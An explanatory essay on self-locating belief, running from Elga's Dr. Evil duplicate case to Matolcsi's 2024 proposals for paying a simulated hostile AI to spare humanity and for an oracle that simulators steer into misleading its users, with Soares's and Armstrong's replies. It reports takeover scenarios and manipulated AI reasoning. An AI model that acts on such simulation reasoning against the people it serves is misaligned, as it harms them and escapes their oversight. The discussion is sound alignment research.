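The people in Ines's world could influence Omar only if his reasoning reflected what they would do. Someone who can send him a message can influence him more directly by making copies of him, showing them the same message, and leaving him to wonder whether he is one of the copies. The best-known example is in Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004).

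Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the Moon, planning to destroy the Earth with a bomb. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a letter saying that it has just made a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil and is reading the same letter. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the group will treat him well. Otherwise, it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the group never sends false or misleading messages. The letter begins "Dear Sir" because a name would tell the reader which of the two he was.

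The group can't harm Dr. Evil, so if he is certain who he is and doesn't care about duplicates, he has no reason to surrender. But Dup has the same memories and would be just as certain that he is Dr. Evil, and he would be wrong. Elga concludes that whoever reads the message should think he is equally likely to be either man, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

Dup never does anything to Dr. Evil. If Dr. Evil believed the letter, he would have the same reason to surrender even if no duplicate existed.

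### How sure can Dr. Evil be of who he is?

Dr. Evil might answer that he remembers growing up as Dr. Evil. Elga replies with the case of O'Leary, who is locked in the boot of his car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes, he remembers no earlier waking, but this is no evidence that it is one o'clock, because he would remember none at two either. Dr. Evil can likewise trust that the events he remembers happened to Dr. Evil without trusting that they happened to him.

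Elga's indifference principle says that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. A centred world is a possible world with one person and one time marked in it. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked people can't tell their situations apart. The principle applies only when a person believes that her own world contains someone in a state she couldn't distinguish from hers, so it doesn't require her to take seriously the idea that she is a brain in a vat in some other possible world. In a story by the philosopher Hartry Field, a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that they are all receiving the experiences of a maintenance man dusting brains in vats, which gives him good reason to worry that he is one of them.

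To argue for the principle, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Let a be the credence Al should have, on waking, that he is Al. He then gives a credence of 0.1a to being Al with the coin heads, and 0.9(1 − a) to being the duplicate with the coin tails. If he learns that one of these two combinations is true, his credence in heads becomes

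0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)).

Elga claims that it should still be 10%, which is possible only if a is 1/2. He defends the claim with a variant in which the researchers let only Al wake if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate wake if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows that one of the two combinations is true. Before going to sleep, Al gave heads a credence of 10%, and Elga says he has since neither gained nor lost information about the coin.

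Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that this reasoning is circular. On waking, Al has lost the information that he is Al, and he has learned that his identity matches the result of the toss. If a, his credence that he is Al before he takes this match into account, were 0.9, the match should raise his credence in heads from 10% to 0.09/0.18, or 50%. It stays at 10% only if he already divides his credence evenly between the two identities. Elga told them by email that he could treat the 10% as a premise that is plausible in its own right. They agree that this would remove the circularity, but they don't find the premise plausible without the principle. They still consider equal credences reasonable when there is no reason to favour either identity, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plan.

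The premise has some independent support. In a thousand runs of the variant, the coin would land heads about a hundred times, so people who woke and gave heads a credence of 50% would be badly calibrated. However, this treats a duplicate's mistake as equal to one of Al's, which someone who rejects the principle might not accept.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that Elga treats ignorance like knowledge of the odds. A gambler has good reason to give each number on a fair roulette wheel the same probability, but nobody has a comparable reason to give an exact probability to a war. Weatherson would let O'Leary's credence that it is one o'clock be a range, perhaps from 0.2 to 0.8, and use the same range for two o'clock, which treats both possibilities alike without setting either at one half.

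Weatherson thinks that learning something can turn a known probability into a range. Suppose Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. When she hears that Mack won, she learns that the die showed 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so she can no longer be confident that the chance of a 2 is one in six. Weatherson thinks Al's credence in heads becomes vague in the same way once it depends on who he is.

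The indifference principle also has trouble with infinitely many duplicates. In one example, Dr. Evil puts a number on the left leg of each copy of a woman called Morgan. He also wipes every copy's memory repeatedly and records the number of wipes on her right leg. Morgan can't see either number. If she learned that the left number was 57, the right number could still have any of 58 values up to 57 or infinitely many values above it, so by the indifference principle she should be certain that the right number is larger. But if she learned the right number instead, she should be certain that the left number is at least as large. Weatherson counts this against the principle, though the problem doesn't arise for a reader with nine duplicates.

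### How many duplicates does it take?

Elga gives no figures for the choice itself. Suppose the reader loses 80 by surrendering, whether he is the original or a duplicate, because a duplicate would be just as sorry to give up the plan. A duplicate who refuses loses 100. With n duplicates, refusing has an expected loss of 100 × n / (n + 1).

| Duplicates | Chance that the reader is a duplicate | Expected loss from refusing | Better choice |
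|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | Refuse |
| 4 | 80% | 80 | Either |
| 9 | 90% | 90 | Surrender |
| 99 | 99% | 99 | Surrender |

The result depends on the assumption that a duplicate also loses 80 by surrendering. If only the original loses 80 and there is one duplicate, the expected loss from surrendering is 40, and the reader should surrender.

Weatherson's ranges lead to less definite conclusions. With one duplicate and a range from 0.2 to 0.8 for the chance of being the original, the expected loss from refusing is between 20 and 80, so refusing is never worse than surrendering. With nine duplicates, a range that treats everyone alike might run from 1/18 to 1/2. The expected loss from refusing is then between 50 and about 94, so it is unclear what the reader should do.

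A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) can accept the calculation, because a duplicate who refuses causes his own torture. The argument depends on uncertainty about identity, as it does when a predictor simulates the chooser, but it requires the reader of the message to care about different things. The simulated chooser in Newcomb's problem had to care about the money of the person outside, whereas Dr. Evil has to care about his own pain, whoever he turns out to be. If he wanted only to destroy the Earth, he should refuse however many duplicates there were, since his choice affects the Earth only if he is the original.

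Dr. Evil could also prepare for the letter by installing brains in vats in his battlestation, each in the same state as his own and each due to be tortured if it surrenders. If the group makes nine duplicates, one such brain is enough to make refusing the better choice. There are then 11 possible readers, so refusing has an expected loss of 9/11 × 100, or about 82, while surrendering has an expected loss of 80 plus 1/11 × 100, or about 89. If the group makes 99 duplicates instead, surrendering is better again, with an expected loss of about 81 compared with 98 for refusing. Dr. Evil can respond with more brains. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race".

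### Refusing as a policy

The argument so far assumes that the duplicates already exist. But the Philosophy Defense Force made them because it expected Dr. Evil to surrender. If it had known that he would refuse however many duplicates it made, it would have had no reason to make any. He would therefore lose nothing if he were known to refuse, but 80 if he were known to surrender.

Functional decision theory (FDT) favours refusing to surrender if the group decides what to do by working out how Dr. Evil reasons. Under causal decision theory (CDT), he should try to commit himself to refusing before the letter comes, but if he hasn't done so and there are nine duplicates, he should surrender.

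The policy fails if the sender is likely to carry out the threat anyway, either because it has misjudged him or because it enjoys torturing duplicates. Suppose it would make nine duplicates with probability x even for a man with a reputation for refusing. If, before any letter arrives, he considers himself equally likely to become any of the people who will read one, his expected loss from refusing is 90x. This is better than losing 80 unless x is above 8/9. A sender that can't observe or predict his policy won't be deterred by it, so x could easily be that high.

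Someone can refuse threats without refusing offers. If they are known to accept good offers, others have a reason to make them, and can use copies to do so.

### Paying a simulated AI to spare people

Matolcsi (2024) proposes such an offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a reply to Nate Soares, who had argued that simulation arguments wouldn't stop a hostile AI from killing everyone. The earliest version of the idea Matolcsi knows of is a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

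Suppose humanity builds a friendly superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people, and comes to control a large part of the universe. Matolcsi wants humanity to spend a small share of its resources simulating worlds that are about to build superintelligences. When a hostile AI takes over a simulated world, the simulators watch what it does. If it leaves the people on Earth alone and changes its own code so that it can never harm them, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the unsimulated universe. Otherwise they give it at most a server to run on.

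The AI must change its code before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is simulated, and trying to find out first counts as a failure. If the AI could wait and then discovered that it was not simulated, it would be free to kill everyone.

Now suppose that humanity fails and a hostile AI takes over at the base level. It can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations. If it only wants to turn planets into paperclips, sparing the Earth costs it one planet at the base level and gains it ten in a simulation. With a credence of c that it is in such a simulation, it should spare the Earth when

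10c > 1 − c

c > 1/11.

The people it spares survive because people in worlds where things went better would run simulations. Matolcsi considers this equivalent to acausal trade, in which the successful worlds give up ten planets to save one in a world that failed.

He doesn't want to torture simulated AIs, and says the scheme isn't a threat because most AIs would be glad that the simulators had made extra versions of them. Soares replied that this depends on what the AI values. An AI that cares about how well its copies do on average might be better off if nobody had made the simulated ones. In that case, it would treat the offer as a threat and ignore it, so that nobody would have a reason to make the offer.

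The AI might also lose more than a planet by sparing the Earth. If it has to build its first factories elsewhere, it will start expanding later, and some galaxies will move out of reach. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that one five-billionth of the reachable universe is lost this way each year. Rival civilisations might raise the loss from a year's delay to one part in a hundred million. Matolcsi thinks enough people would give a ten-millionth of humanity's resources to cover it.

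### Would the simulators keep their promise?

Matolcsi wanted to commit himself to the scheme now because he feared that once he was safe, he would see better uses for ten planets. In a comment on his post, Wei Dai objects that nothing anyone does today could bind people in the far future, just as an adult would ignore a promise he had made as a child to spend all his money on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answers that a rich adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on them. Wei Dai thinks even such a small share would matter much more to people who had found a good use for every planet. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, thinks no commitment is needed in most cases.

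Even a modest credence that people will keep the promise is enough for the AI if the reward is ten times what it gives up. But Wei Dai's objection lowers that credence, because the simulations won't exist if people decide not to run the scheme.

The commenter Lucius Bushnaq points out that the hostile AI can run simulations too. Suppose humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning and would run a million simulations if it did. That averages about 1,000 simulations for each real takeover. If an AI that takes over then runs 100,000 simulations of its own early life, a young AI should think it has only about a 1% chance of being in one of humanity's simulations.

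Matolcsi replies that the main expense is paying the simulated AIs, and that the hostile AI would have to outbid humanity. The figures support him. A simulated AI loses nothing by sparing a simulated Earth unless its simulators reward it for doing otherwise. Humanity's 1,000 simulations pay out 10,000 planets on average, while sparing the actual Earth means giving up one. To reverse the young AI's choice, the other 100,000 simulations would have to pay more than a tenth of a planet each for killing people, or over 10,000 planets altogether. An AI that values all planets equally would not pay that much to gain one planet.

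### Soares on branches and entropy

Soares has a different reason for doubting that humanity could offer enough. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe splits into branches that carry different weights. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance of surviving without thinking that it survives in 20% of the branches, because the outcome may already be almost settled. If survival would take 75 more lucky coincidences, each with an even chance, the surviving branches have 2^−75 of the weight. Even if they offered everything they had, they could hardly secure a single star for the branches where humanity dies out.

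Matolcsi answers that the payment could come from branches that split off 200 years ago, or from any civilisation similar enough to have the same idea. Soares says these more distant relatives would have many more failed civilisations to rescue. Matolcsi thinks this makes no difference if there are also more of these relatives, because the ratio of successes to failures is what matters.

Soares's entropy argument is that most of the simulators' payments would go to AIs that exist only in their simulations. Entropy here measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. The simulators' distribution is spread widely because they don't know which hostile AIs actually arise, so they have to simulate many plausible ones.

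Suppose the simulators run two simulations for every real takeover. Only a thousand kinds of hostile AI ever arise at the base level, but the simulators can't tell which, so they choose from a million. An AI that knows it is one of the thousand kinds has evidence that is a thousand times more likely at the base level than in a simulation. The odds that it is simulated fall from 2:1 to 1:500, so by sparing the Earth it would gain about 0.02 planets on average and lose almost one.

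An AI that doesn't know which kinds are real can't reason in this way. It keeps a credence of 2/3 that it is simulated, so on average it gains about 6.7 planets by sparing the Earth and gives up a third of one. Matolcsi gives this answer, and says that an AI that has only just taken over would find it at least as hard as the simulators do to work out which worlds physics makes likely. Every odd fact about its world would be equally surprising whether or not it is simulated, so no such fact should change its credence.

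Soares replied that an AI which sees an orderly universe may assume it has a simple history, even if the AI can't do the calculation to confirm this. He conceded that this step is inelegant and that nobody has a good theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should reason. An AI in a convincing simulation would make the same assumption and be wrong, and in this example two-thirds of the AIs are in simulations. Matolcsi's argument is stronger as long as the AI must decide early. The two couldn't agree, and Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on the verdict of judges they both trusted.

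Soares also thinks an AI that cares only about the outside universe would ignore the number of simulations and look at the total number of planets they would give it. Matolcsi accepts this for an ideal reasoner. But running a million simulations that give ten planets each takes few more resources than running one that gives ten million, and the million might persuade an AI that considers only how likely it is to be simulated.

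### An oracle that thinks it is simulated

An AI that asks only that question is also easy to exploit. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, his other 2024 post, Matolcsi imagines an oracle, a machine that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity is in a dispute with aliens and asks the oracle whether humanity's president will look back with approval on a war, or on giving in. Ordinary reasoning favours war. But the oracle knows that simulating an oracle at a moment like this would take few resources, and concludes that it is probably in such a simulation. It then works out who would run one. If most civilisations that might do so have values closer to the aliens', they will want oracles to recommend giving in, and they can achieve this by showing each simulated oracle a president who regrets the war. So the oracle predicts regret, and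 people at the base level give up their territory.

Suppose the president has a 90% chance of approving of a war at the base level and no chance of doing so in a simulation. An oracle that assigns a 99.9% probability to being simulated will put the probability of approval at 0.09%.

People who rely on the oracle may disagree with it about how likely they are to be simulated. In the story, a farmer whose planet has gone to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle, and the oracle replies that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed.

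Matolcsi regards Christiano's argument about the universal prior as a special case. In Christiano's version, a world gains influence because a short program computes it, whereas in Matolcsi's it does so by running many simulations.

One commenter answered that an oracle that predicts well only in simulations is defective. Matolcsi replied that it reports exactly what it expects to observe, and that the mistake was asking it to. Others doubted that an oracle could learn anything about its simulators' values. Matolcsi replied that any simulators would like humanity to hand power to an AI that worked out what simulators want and served them, so the possibilities don't fully cancel out.

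A very slight preference among the simulators could be enough. Suppose the president would approve of giving in with probability 10% at the base level. If simulators were equally likely to show approval of either choice, the oracle would put war at 50.04% and giving in at 49.96%, and people would still choose war. But if simulators showed approval of war 49.95% of the time and of giving in 50.05% of the time, the oracle would give the higher probability to giving in.

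### How could a reasoner defend itself?

The simplest defence is to give no credence to being in a simulation. An AI that did this would ignore both Matolcsi's offer and any threat. It would also misread strong evidence, and would have to explain a voice coming from every electron in the universe as a quantum fluke. The rule is also hard to write down, because it has to specify which of the countless hypotheses about the world count as simulations. It also wouldn't protect Dup, who would be tortured however sure he was that he was Dr. Evil.

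Matolcsi prefers to weigh each possibility by what is at stake in it. A decision about war matters far more at the base level, where it affects a large part of a universe, than in a short simulation of one machine. Suppose it matters a million times as much. With a 0.1% credence, the base level gets a weight of 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, and the simulations get 0.999. The weighted forecast that the president will approve of the war is then 900 / 1,000.999, or about 89.9%, almost the same as the 90% it would be if no simulations existed.

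He applies the same reasoning to himself. While writing about simulations, he thought it fairly likely that he was in one that would end when he finished, perhaps with a message of thanks in the sky. But he wouldn't bet $100 on seeing the message, since any winnings would be worthless in a world about to end.

This defence doesn't undermine his own offer, because the ten planets at stake are in the unsimulated universe. He regards that offer as a fair deal, whereas the oracle's users were tricked into giving up territory for nothing. The defence doesn't help Dr. Evil, since torture hurts just as much in a laboratory. The defence also requires the reasoner to know what it values. In a separate discussion, a commenter pointed out that an AI which learns its values by observing people could be misled by simulators who showed it fake people with different values.

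Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies how to control AI systems, tried to build a defence into an agent's values. He first considered an agent that is switched on by a random event and rewarded only for the extra value that results from the event. Distant partners in an acausal trade can't observe whether the event happened, so they would act the same way in either case, and the agent would gain nothing by trading with them. But simulators can see an event inside their simulation and respond to it, so an agent that isn't sure whether it is simulated might still act on their wishes.

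Armstrong would fix this by making the agent value outcomes only in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of physics and will last for trillions of years. A simulation detailed enough to meet this standard would count as real. A milder version multiplies the value of each world by a number r, which is close to 1 for plausible worlds and much smaller for miraculous or clearly simulated ones.

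Suppose the hostile AI in Matolcsi's scheme is 99.9% confident that it is simulated, and the discount r is one in a million for simulated worlds. By sparing the Earth, it then gains about 0.00001 planets and loses 0.001, so it refuses. The discount has to cover everything that happens in a world where the agent is simulated, including rewards outside the simulation. Otherwise the ten planets would count in full. If the agent can't change r by its own actions, the discount has the same effect as a lower prior credence in simulations, so the agent can still respond sensibly to strong enough evidence that it is simulated.

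Armstrong says that every such defence has a drawback. An agent that acts as though it isn't simulated loses out if it is. This drawback would be serious for the people in Matolcsi's scheme, because an AI with this defence would have no reason to spare them.

### When only the copies see the message

The letter to Dr. Evil works because he and Dup both receive it. Suppose the Philosophy Defense Force could send nothing to the Moon and showed the letter only to nine duplicates. Anyone who read it would then know he was a duplicate and would surrender. Dr. Evil would see no letter, conclude that he was the original, and carry on with his plan, unaffected by the duplicates' surrender.

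If the letter reaches every duplicate but reaches the original only with probability m, a reader's credence that he is a duplicate is 9/(9 + m). This is always at least 90%, so anyone who reads the letter surrenders. But the original surrenders only if he reads it, so the group's chance of saving the Earth is m, no matter how many duplicates it makes.

A participant in another online discussion used this point against stories in which a distant superintelligence threatens people on Earth by simulating them. The superintelligence is cut off from Earth, so it can't tell the originals what it wants. It can't tell exact copies of them either, because copies that received a message would know they were simulated and would no longer be in the same position as the originals. A distant simulator can therefore influence people on Earth only if they work out its demands for themselves and then decide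 to act on them.

Matolcsi's offer avoids the difficulty because its terms are already public at the base level. An AI that takes over there could read his post, and simulators who reproduced the period would reproduce the post too. He says he wrote it mainly to give a future AI this evidence.
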